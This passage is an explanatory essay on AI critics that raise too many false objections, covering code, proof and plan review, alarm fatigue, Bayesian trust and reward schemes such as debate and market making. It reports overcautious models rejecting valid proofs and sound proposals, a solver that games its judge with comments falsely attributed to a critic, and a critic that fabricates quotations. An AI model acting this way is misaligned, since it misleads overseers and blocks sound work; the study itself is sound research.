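Running code ought to settle many of these questions, but only if the critic runs the program it is reviewing. Farrag gave 300 of the Python programs to a Codex agent that used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and was allowed to run them. The agent accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. It used commands in 171 of its reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version of the program, so it never tested whether the original had the fault.

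*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how much a single test can matter. Over 31 days, Agarwal used AI agents to look for flaws in security software, compilers and the official C++ standard. One group of agents proposed flaws. In the next two rounds, some agents argued that each flaw was real while others tried to disprove it. Some of the sceptics saw only the claim, so the argument for it could not sway them. Security flaws that survived were tested in practice where possible, then reviewed by a model from a different developer.

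This process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws. The campaign led to four CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, and several smaller fixes.

Agarwal made the practical test compulsory after more than 80 agents wrongly endorsed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. An attacker would have sent altered copies of an encrypted message and used OpenSSL's responses to help decrypt it. Ten agents were assigned specifically to review this claim, and all ten confirmed it.

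Then a fresh agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two that used a wrong key returned identical values, so the attacker would have learned nothing. The other agents had all assumed that a message in the right format would yield its real key, which is true of the original message but not of the altered copies.

If ten reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of endorsing a false claim, all ten would do so about six times in a million. But models trained on similar data are far from independent. Agarwal cites research in which pairs of language models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. A hospital that asked ten copies of one model to vote on an objection might therefore learn little more than from asking once.

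Agents can also agree to reject a real flaw. They unanimously dismissed one in lcms2, a library for handling colour in images, because it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. Another agent, with different instructions, found that a 4.8-kilobyte file was enough, and the flaw became one of the four CVEs.

Agarwal did not measure how many other real flaws the process discarded, so we can't read the 79% as the share of suspicions that were noise. One person ran the whole campaign and changed the rules during it, so it is hard to know which rules helped.

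AI filters seem to work better on warnings from conventional bug-finding programs. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 warnings from one such program at the Chinese company Tencent. Of these, 328 were false alarms, and developers spent 10 to 20 minutes checking each warning. A filter that combined a language model with conventional program analysis removed 94–98% of the false alarms. If it kept every real bug, the share of warnings that were real would rise from 24% to at least 84%. The paper reports that the filter kept a high share of the real bugs, so the true figure may not be far below that.

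Agarwal considers this a different problem from filtering an AI critic's objections. The conventional program follows fixed rules, whereas a language model that checks another model's claims may share that model's misconceptions.

### Proofs and scientific papers

A critic can't run a mathematical proof written in ordinary language the way it can run a program, so it has to rely on reasoning. In the test that also showed how often models reject bad proofs for bad reasons, Kong and colleagues found two quite different kinds of critic.

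| Model | Valid proofs wrongly rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The first two models catch more bad proofs but also reject about one in five good proofs. The other two approve nearly all the good proofs along with most of the bad ones.

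GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness. The model treated customary omissions, harmless notation or equivalent wording as serious errors. Most of the false objections to code were not nitpicks of this kind. Because the model mistook nitpicks in proofs for fatal flaws, its ratings of how serious each objection is would give a reviewer little help.

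Most of the flaws GPT-5.5 missed were gaps in reasoning or incomplete arguments, which a reader finds by following the whole proof. The laboratory flaw in the hospital plan is this kind of flaw.

Tests on scientific papers reveal less about noise. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a test that plants errors in papers and counts how many an AI reviewer finds. If the reviewer criticises a passage that nobody altered, the criticism may be invented, or it may identify a real mistake in the original. Only an expert could tell, so the test measures recall but not precision. The test also used a language model to plant the errors, which may have produced more of the kinds that other language models easily spot.

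*PRISM* (2026) compares AI reviewers with human ones. Reviewer2, an AI system, had the highest recall of critical flaws at every conference in the study, between 59% and 68%, but it also reported an unusually large number of flaws. DeepReview, another AI system, reported far fewer and found about as many critical flaws as people did. A ranking by recall alone would put Reviewer2 first even if few of its comments were worth reading, just as it would favour Critic A in the hospital example.

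### Plans

There is very little evidence about how well AI critics judge plans. No published test seems to have had experts sort a critic's objections to long, practical plans into material flaws, nitpicks and invented problems. So nobody can reliably say what share of a critic's objections to something like the hospital plan would be real flaws.

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) examined this question for models that check their own work. Much of this research uses formal planning problems, in which a definition lists what must be true before each action. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), the model checks those conditions for every action, works out the resulting situation and continues to the end of the plan. The hospital plan has no such list. It doesn't state that the new laboratory link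 must work before step 34 closes the old one, so a critic would have to know that already.

The closest large test is *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which turned 1,099 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference into research proposals by removing the results and keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments. It labelled 641 proposals sound and 458 weak, based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve language models then judged each proposal, first with ordinary instructions and then with strict instructions to reject anything not clearly strong. The last column is calculated from the study's averages.

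| Instructions | Weak proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 8.2% | 69% |
| Strict | 80.1% | 63.8% | 47% |

With ordinary instructions, the models approved 74% of the weak proposals. With strict instructions, they rejected most of the sound proposals as well, and their accuracy was only a little above the 42% that a critic would get by rejecting everything. GPT-5.4 did reject every proposal under the strict instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, rejecting 72% of the weak proposals and 34% of the sound ones.

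The conference's reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Under ordinary instructions, the models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

The models did notice glaring mistakes. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A critic tested only on obvious planted flaws could therefore look far better than it would on real plans. Ho and colleagues also scored only the verdicts, so even a correct rejection might have rested on an invented flaw. Newer models may do better than the twelve tested.

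*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) sets a more demanding task, using plans for physical activities that each contain one planted flaw. The model has to name the exact step, identify the type of flaw, explain why it breaks the plan and repair it with as small a change as possible. A model that rewrites the whole plan gets partial credit at best. The hospital's reviewer wants much the same from each objection. But because every plan has a flaw, the task doesn't measure how often a critic would object to a sound one.

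Smaller pieces of evidence are mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an AI critic of task plans that reached up to 90% recall and 100% precision. In *VReAct* (2026), a tiny pilot study, an AI judge rejected all five plans it saw. It may have been right to, because only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan reached the correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs that did not follow one. But because the judge rejected every plan, the study doesn't show whether it could recognise a good one.

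Flaws in a plan are still hard to find after the agent has carried it out. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people examined 2,620 records of AI agents at work and marked every step as right or wrong. Mistakes in reasoning and planning were the most likely to start a failure. Current models could not reliably find where each failure began, even with a full record of what had happened.

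## How do reviewers decide how far to trust a critic that over-flags?

Without good figures on how often AI critics are right about plans, a reviewer has to judge her critic by its own record. She can use probability theory to do this, and research on alarms suggests what mistakes she is likely to make.

### What one objection should change

Suppose that in plans like the hospital's, one step in 20 has a material flaw. Before she reads any objections, the reviewer should give each step a 5% chance of being flawed. Then the critic objects to step 29. How much she should worry depends on how often the critic objects to flawed steps and how often it objects to sound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines the two:

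odds after an objection = odds before × (share of flawed steps flagged ÷ share of sound steps flagged)

A step with a 5% chance of being flawed has odds of 1 to 19 of being flawed. If the critic flags 80% of flawed steps and 20% of sound ones, an objection multiplies those odds by 80/20, or 4. They become 4 to 19, which is a 17% chance. The critic leaves 20% of flawed steps and 80% of sound ones unflagged, so if it doesn't object, the odds are divided by 4 and the chance falls to 1.3%.

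| Flawed steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 6% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 1% | 51% | 4.1% |

The critic in the top row objects to most of the plan's steps, so an objection from it should barely change the reviewer's mind. When it doesn't object to a step, she can be as confident in that step as she would be if the critic in the middle row hadn't objected, but this would happen for only 11 or 12 of the 60 steps.

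### Learning from a track record

The reviewer seldom knows these rates, but she can estimate the chance that the next objection is real from how earlier ones turned out. Suppose she starts out expecting one objection in ten to be real. She isn't sure of this, so she gives it only as much weight as if she had already checked ten objections and found one real. She then reads 40 objections and finds two real ones. Her new estimate is

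(1 + 2) ÷ (10 + 40) = 3 ÷ 50 = 6%

If the reviewer had started out more confident in her 10% estimate, as if she had already found 10 real objections in 100, the same 40 objections, 2 of them real, would have lowered it only to 12 ÷ 140, or 8.6%.

Suppose checking an objection is worth her time only if it has more than a 10% chance of being real (her threshold, t ÷ V). A 6% chance is too low, so she stops reading the critic's objections. If the next 50 include three real flaws, she misses all three, possibly including the laboratory link.

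A reviewer who stops reading a critic's objections also stops learning how accurate it is. She can discover that she trusts a critic too much by continuing to read its objections, but if she trusts it too little and stops, she never sees the evidence that would correct her, even if the critic's developers improve it. Forty objections are also a small sample, since a critic that is right 10% of the time has about a 22% chance of producing two or fewer real flaws in 40 tries. Given the reviewer's initial beliefs about this critic, there is still a 12% chance that it is right more than 10% of the time.

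### How people respond to false alarms

Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, called the loss of credibility after false alarms the false alarm effect and studied it by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. In one design, from the chapter *It's Now or Never*, volunteers heard three warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any time before the shock. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. If reviewers also make up their minds early, they may decide from the first few objections on a list how carefully to read the rest.

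Evidence from real disasters is mixed on whether false alarms make people less responsive to warnings. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that people become less likely over time to act on warnings about hazards with many false alarms. But Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, note that much of the earlier research, including work on hurricanes and floods, found no such effect.

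Researchers studying American tornado warnings, 74% of which had been false over the previous five years, interviewed people within a month of a warning. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, but it did predict whether they took protective action. A reviewer might likewise react to how often a critic raises false flags without being able to say how often that is.

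Alarms can also affect what people do when no alarm sounds. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to act when the warning comes on, and reliance as the tendency to do nothing while it stays off. The hospital's reviewer complies when she checks a step that the critic flagged, and relies on the critic when she skips a step that it didn't flag.

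A reviewer could safely rely on the silence of a critic that never missed a flaw, however many false objections it made. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Each did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and in half of them the gauge went out of its safe range. One group worked unaided. The other groups had an alarm that was perfect, gave false alarms or missed out-of-range readings, and the researchers told them which kind of mistake to expect.

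| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures announced, out of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms in 40 normal trials | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Detection score (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |

In the false-alarm group, an alarm raised the chance of a failure only from 50% to 56%, while silence meant nothing was wrong. These students should have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they tracked the target less accurately than the group with the perfect alarm, even on trials where nothing failed and no alarm sounded. They were also slower and less accurate at spotting failures than students with no alarm at all. Misses did less damage, and when the alarm that missed failures did sound, students responded as quickly as those with the perfect one.

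Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. The alarm's interruptions may also have distracted the students. Each group had only eight students, and the researchers dropped one for unusually poor tracking. The alarm gave the students no reasons, whereas a reviewer can read a critic's argument. But if she reacts the same way, she will spend time checking false objections and also rechecking steps that the critic was right not to flag.

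### What doctors do with drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn that the dose is too high or that the drug could interact with another. The doctor can usually override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46% and 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors in one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, and that such rates have stayed high for 20 years.

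Overriding most alerts can be the right response to a noisy system. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital whose software issued 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. Almost half of all alerts were about the same combination of two types of blood thinner.

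Other studies found more mistaken overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that prescribers at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% appropriate. A study of intensive care, summarised by the medical insurer CRICO, found that about four in five overrides were appropriate. The inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug.

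Doctors who override alerts are mostly ignoring noise, but they also ignore some serious warnings. Habit may be one reason. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians overlook the true ones.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much to process, or they may become less sensitive to an alert they have seen many times. If overload is the problem for reviewers of AI plans, the critic should raise fewer objections of every kind, but if repetition is the problem, removing repeats may be enough. A British study cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing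 patterns* (2026) found that nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. This is consistent with overload, but the nurses were describing their own behavior, and those with more alerts may also have had harder shifts.

A reviewer who seems untroubled by a noisy critic may have stopped reading it, so asking reviewers whether they feel overwhelmed may not reveal the problem. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one clinician reported no fatigue because staff had stopped relying on the alerts.

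### Google's 10% limit

Google switches off noisy code-checking tools before its programmers learn to ignore them. Its Tricorder system runs many of these tools and shows their warnings while people review a change to a program. The programmer can click "Not useful" on a warning, and a reviewer can click "Please fix". If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for a tool rises above 10%, the Tricorder team switches it off until its makers improve it. The team rarely has to switch a tool off permanently.

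Google also expects programmers to think that at least 90% of these warnings point to a real issue. One of its engineers chose the figure somewhat arbitrarily, but it seems to keep programmers satisfied, and other companies use similar limits. Google reports that Tricorder's overall rate of effective false positives (warnings that programmers don't act on) is just below 5%.

Some complaints were about correct warnings. One tool warned programmers when they gave a text-formatting command too many values. They complained every week that the tool had miscounted, but its count was right because the command ignored most of the formatting codes they had used. The makers rewrote the warning to explain this, and the complaints stopped. A critic's developers should therefore read the objections that reviewers reject before concluding that the critic made them up.

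Google at first let programmers hide results from tools they disliked, which kept it from learning about faults in those tools. When it removed that option, programmers immediately complained, and their complaints revealed the faults. One tool for C++, for example, had been checking files in a different language and producing useless results. If the hospital's reviewer quietly skips a whole class of objections, the critic's developers may likewise never learn what is wrong with them.

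A 10% limit on false alarms would be far too strict for the hospital plan. The reviewer wants to see even objections with just over a 10% chance of being real, while Google's standard requires 90%. Google can tolerate losing some real warnings because tests and human reviewers may still catch the same bugs. The hospital may have no other check before step 58 erases the old database.

### Trusting a critic too much

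A reviewer can also believe objections that she should reject. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, a 2001 experiment by Meyer, students looked for a visual signal with help from a warning indicator. When the indicator was worthless, they learned to give it less weight but kept responding to it throughout the experiment. It was particularly hard to ignore when it was part of the display they were judging. This may be a reason to list a critic's objections separately instead of marking them on the plan.

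The students in Dixon's false-alarm group knew what to expect but still agreed with 35% of the false alarms. AI reviewers can be even more likely to accept false alarms, as GPT-5 was with the invalid bug reports in the test by Zheng and colleagues.

A confident tone makes an invented flaw more persuasive, but it is evidence of a real flaw only if the critic is confident more often when it is right. Suppose a critic writes "this will certainly fail" in 90% of its real objections and 80% of its false ones. If an objection starts with a 10% chance of being real, those words should raise that chance to only 11%.

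The reviewer may also take a clean review as proof that the plan is safe. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes. How much a clean review should reassure her depends on how often the critic approves bad plans. In a study by Ho and colleagues, AI models given ordinary instructions approved most of the weak research proposals they judged. By Bayes' rule, their approval lowered the chance that a proposal was weak from 42% to only 37%.

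Telling people about a critic's misses may help. In Dixon's experiment, students who knew their alarm would miss some failures went along with its silence in only 5% of the failures it missed. But the alarm missed 80% of all failures, which would make anyone wary. A reviewer would have less reason to keep looking if the critic seldom missed a flaw.

A critic's reputation can also influence the reviewer. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of HackerOne reports that were nearly identical in wording but had received different decisions. The reporter with the higher reputation score got the better result in 60% of the pairs, and the reporter with the lower score did in 25%. The two had equal scores in the rest. Excluding these ties, the reporter with the higher score got the better result in 70% of pairs.

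One pair of reports concerned clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a website inside another page so that visitors click on things by mistake. Both websites lacked the same protection, and the reporters sent similar demonstrations. Palo Alto Software fixed the problem, which was reported by someone with a score of 8,342. Kubernetes, which makes software for running programs on many computers, took no action on a report from someone with a score of 44, because the attack could not change anything sensitive.

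The two websites may have faced different risks, so this pair doesn't prove bias. Two reports can also use nearly the same words but differ in one important detail. Zheng and colleagues then looked at reports that a trained language model had classified as invalid. Human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from reporters with above-median reputations and 31% of the others. The reviewers may have been lenient towards reporters with better reputations, or those reporters may have found real flaws that the model missed.

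A critic's good record is a sound reason to read their objections first. But once the reviewer has checked an objection, the critic's name should not affect her verdict. To avoid being swayed by it, she could have a colleague remove the critics' names, including those of AI models, before she decides.

### Keeping a noisy critic useful

The reviewer's estimate of 6% treats all the critic's objections alike. Suppose 10 of the 40 she read were about patient data, including both of the real ones, and the other 30 were about staffing. If she starts each type's count at one real objection out of ten, her estimate becomes 3 ÷ 20, or 15%, for patient data and 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%, for staffing. She should keep reading the first type and could stop reading the second. Splitting them this way works only if she has read enough objections of each type. With 20 types and two objections in each, she would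 learn very little about any of them.

Separating alerts by type also makes them easier to repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) gives examples from a hospital. An alert for doctors to check a patient's home medications went off when they opened the form before the pharmacists had finished with it. Another, about suicide risk, was based on old diagnoses such as depression instead of the reason the patient had come to hospital.

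The critic could also state the probability that each objection is real. To encourage honest answers, its developers can use a proper scoring rule, which gives the critic its highest average score when it states the probability it actually believes. A common one is

score = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

where the outcome is 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it is not. Suppose the critic believes that an objection has a 20% chance of being real.

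| Stated probability | Score if real | Score if not real | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The critic scores best by answering 20%. Its average score falls by the square of the difference between its answer and its actual estimate, so a large exaggeration lowers the score far more than a small one.

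Squaring the difference rewards the critic for reporting its actual confidence. If the score were 1 minus the plain difference, an honest answer of 20% would average 0.68 and an answer of 0% would average 0.80, so the critic would do better to claim certainty. Shao and colleagues used a plain difference to train DeepSeek's critic of proofs, which makes sense for choosing a verdict but not for teaching a critic to report its doubts.

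Scoring each objection this way would give the critic a new reason to file noise. It could raise hundreds of absurd objections, give each a 0% chance of being real and get a full point for every one. The developers could prevent this by asking for a probability for each of the plan's 60 steps, so that the critic can't raise its score by objecting more often. They would need a separate question for flaws that involve several steps, like the one about the laboratory. Someone would also have to find out which flaws are real, at least for a random sample of steps.

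A critic's stated probabilities can be useful even when they are wrong. If only 15% of the objections it rates at 60% turn out to be real, the reviewer can treat a 60% rating as 15%.

She can then decide what to read first by multiplying the chance that each objection is real by the harm the flaw would do. An objection with a 5% chance of preventing $15,000 of damage is worth $750 on average, before the cost of checking it. One with a 40% chance of preventing $300 of damage is worth $120, so she should read it later, although it is more likely to be right. This ranking depends on honest estimates of harm. The drug alerts that doctors overrode 88.2% of the time were all labelled very severe, so a label alone does not make people pay attention.

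Some hospitals have tried sorting alerts by severity, requiring a reason before anyone can override a serious one, or using software that learns which alerts each doctor ignores and then hides them. All three have proved workable at single hospitals. The last is risky because it learns from doctors' mistakes as well as their good decisions. About a third of the primary care overrides were inappropriate, and software trained on overrides like those could learn to hide warnings that doctors should have heeded.

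The reviewer can protect herself from this, and from her own early misjudgements, by checking a random sample of the objections she would otherwise skip. The pharmacists who reviewed doctors' overrides did something similar. She could spend one of her ten hours on each plan checking four skipped objections. She has to choose them at random, because checking only those that look most promising would teach her little about the rest.

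Suppose the developers release a better version of the critic, and 20% of its objections are now real. Starting from 3 in 50, she would need to check about 20 objections, over five plans, to bring her estimate back to 10%. If she knows the critic has changed, she should give its old record less weight. At a fifth of the weight, 3 in 50 becomes 0.6 in 10. One real flaw among the first four objections she checks would then raise her estimate to 1.6 ÷ 14, or 11%, and she would start reading the critic's objections again.

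## How can a critic be rewarded when nobody can confirm the flaw?

Step 31 of the hospital plan trains the nurses with a two-hour video. A critic warns that within a year many of them will be skipping the new system's medication checks. The reviewer could settle the objection to step 23 by running that step on a few made-up patients, but no test she can run now will show what the nurses will do in a year. If she replaces the video with classroom training and the nurses keep making the checks, she still won't know whether the video would have been enough.

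Bounties, fines for false objections and meta-verification all need someone who can tell whether an objection is right. Without that person, the hospital has to reward something that usually goes along with being right. It could base the reward on what the reviewer decides, how many planted flaws the critic finds, whether other critics agree, or what happens later, but a critic can do well on any of these without being right.

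### Paying according to the decision

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can be cheaper to hire two people to argue opposite sides than to hire one impartial investigator.

Suppose the reviewer has to choose between delaying the hospital's move, bringing it forward and keeping the planned date. There may be a good reason to delay, such as badly trained nurses, and a good reason to hurry, such as an old database that keeps failing. Looking for either reason takes $60 of work and has a 25% chance of success. If both reasons turn up, they cancel out and she keeps the date. She cannot see how hard anyone looked, so she pays only according to her decision. The argument then runs as follows:

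1. She hires one impartial critic to look for both reasons. If she paid him when the date stayed the same, he could earn the money by doing nothing, so she pays him only if the date changes.
2. Looking for a reason to hurry helps him if there turns out to be no reason to delay. But if he finds both, they cancel out and he loses his reward.
3. He will therefore make both searches only for a large reward, which is $480 in this example. The date changes 37.5% of the time, so she pays $180 on average for $120 of work. If each search had a 50% chance of success, no reward would be large enough.
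4. She could instead hire two advocates, paying one only for a delay and the other only for an earlier date. Neither can spoil his own case by searching, so a reward of $320 is enough. Each wins 18.75% of the time and earns $60 on average, which is exactly what his work costs.

A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, also finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones. It extends the theory to payments that depend on both the decision and the information an agent provides.

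Paying advocates according to the decision discourages nitpicks, because nitpicks don't change decisions. But the theory assumes that any evidence an advocate produces is genuine. If the advocate for delay invents a study of nurses and the reviewer can't tell, he earns the same $320 as he would for a real one. The reviewer's main protection is the other advocate, who has a reason to expose the fake study.

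### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a similar contest for training AI systems. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action. A person then judges which gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

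In a debate about step 31, the planner might say the video teaches the medication check, and the critic might reply that it doesn't. The reviewer can't predict what the nurses will do, but she can watch that part of the video. The side that is right has a reason to steer the debate towards a small point she can check. The limit on statements also discourages nitpicks. A critic who uses one on a department's old name has fewer left to argue about the nurses, and the planner can answer that the name doesn't affect the plan.

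In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method on maths problems. The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of the training. One model played both solver and critic, first writing a solution and then criticising it. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the solution's final answer was right. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

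Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it almost always inserted comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, whereas with a critic it peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training on the right answers gave 77.3%.

The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped. It also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These nitpicks rarely won a majority, but they sometimes won a vote or two, and each vote added 0.125 to the critic's reward. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but conceding earned close to nothing, so by the end it rarely did. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no difference. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began making up quotations from the solution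 and easily swayed the judge.

The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it won almost every debate with long critiques, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Their blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The researchers accept that such a critic may lie, because they keep only the solver after training. This method might give the hospital a better planner, but the reviewer should not expect an honest critic from it.

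A weak judge may do better with a critic that is free to agree. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose an answer and a critic say whether it agreed, without training either model. They compared this setup with one in which the judge heard only the proposer's defence. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points. The judge also accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

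In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that the hospital should ask whether the critic is better than the reviewer at spotting flaws, and whether she will check what it says. Letting the two sides answer each other added no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

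*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also tested human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
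| People, after hearing one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, and the gain for people may overstate how much they learned. Each question had two possible answers, so people who ended up confused and guessed would have scored 50%. About half the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% could come from people who lost confidence in a wrong belief without learning the right one. If the hospital paid its critic based on the verdicts of judges like these, the wrong side would still win 42% of the time.

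### Paying for changing the reviewer's mind

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different game in *AI safety via market making*. One model, the predictor, estimates how likely the reviewer is to end up believing a claim, such as "step 31 is flawed". A critic then makes an argument to move that estimate as far as possible. The two models repeat this until no argument changes the estimate. The predictor's reward depends on how close its estimates were to the reviewer's final belief, and the critic's reward for each argument is the size of the change it causes.

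Suppose the predictor's estimate starts at 20%. The critic mentions a hospital where nurses who had watched a video skipped the checks, and the estimate rises to 60%, which earns the critic 0.40. The critic then mentions that the video at that hospital never covered the checks, and the estimate falls to 25%, which earns another 0.35. The estimate doesn't change again, and the reviewer ends up 25% sure that the step is a flaw. The predictor loses reward for its 60% estimate. With practice, it learns to expect the rebuttal and stays near 25% after the misleading argument, so that argument earns the critic almost nothing.

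Nitpicks earn nothing either, because they don't change what the reviewer believes. Nor do repeats, because the estimate already takes them into account.

The critic could still exploit the order of its arguments. Suppose it has two arguments that each raise the estimate by 20 points and two that each lower it by 20. If it presents all four together, the estimate doesn't change and the critic earns nothing. If it presents them one at a time, alternating between raising and lowering the estimate, it earns 0.80 in total. Hubinger proposes training a critic that optimizes only for its next reward, and continuing to check that it does. Debate requires checking that a model isn't planning beyond the end of the whole debate, which he suspects is harder.

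The game rewards the critic for what the reviewer ends up believing, which may be false. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments might convince people more than true ones. A commenter on his post added that the reviewer's job is harder in this game than in debate, because she has to reach the right conclusion herself instead of picking the better of two arguments.

The commenter gave the example of a reviewer who wants the sum of 1,000 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, the two sides can find which half of the list they disagree about, then which half of that half, and reach a single addition after about ten steps. In Hubinger's game, the reviewer might need about 1,000 steps, because she has no reason to believe what the critic says about each half. The critic could cite the predictor's own estimates for the two halves, but then the reviewer would have to trust those.

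Hubinger's proposal also discards the critic after training and keeps the predictor. The hospital would get a useful estimate of what its reviewer would conclude after hearing all the arguments, but the reviewer would still want to know what to change in the plan. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts the idea to groups of language models, which move a shared "market probability" as they present evidence.

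### Planted flaws

Software testers can estimate how many bugs they have missed by a method called error seeding. Someone plants a known number of flaws, and a critic searches without knowing which flaws are planted. Suppose the hospital plants 20 flaws in a plan, and the critic finds 15 of them along with 6 real ones. He found 75% of the planted flaws. If he also found 75% of the real ones, then

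real flaws in the plan = 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8

and two remain.

This estimate is rough even if the method works perfectly. A critic with a 75% chance of finding each real flaw would find exactly six flaws about 18% of the time if the plan had six, and about 15% of the time if it had ten.

The hospital could also pay the critic for each planted flaw he finds, much as OpenAI used inserted bugs to train CriticGPT. He can't tell which flaws are planted, so he has to look for all of them, including ones that nobody could confirm. Nitpicks earn him nothing because nobody plants them. But he could collect the full reward by objecting to all 60 steps, so the hospital would also need to limit his objections or charge for them. Someone must also remove the planted flaws before the plan goes ahead.

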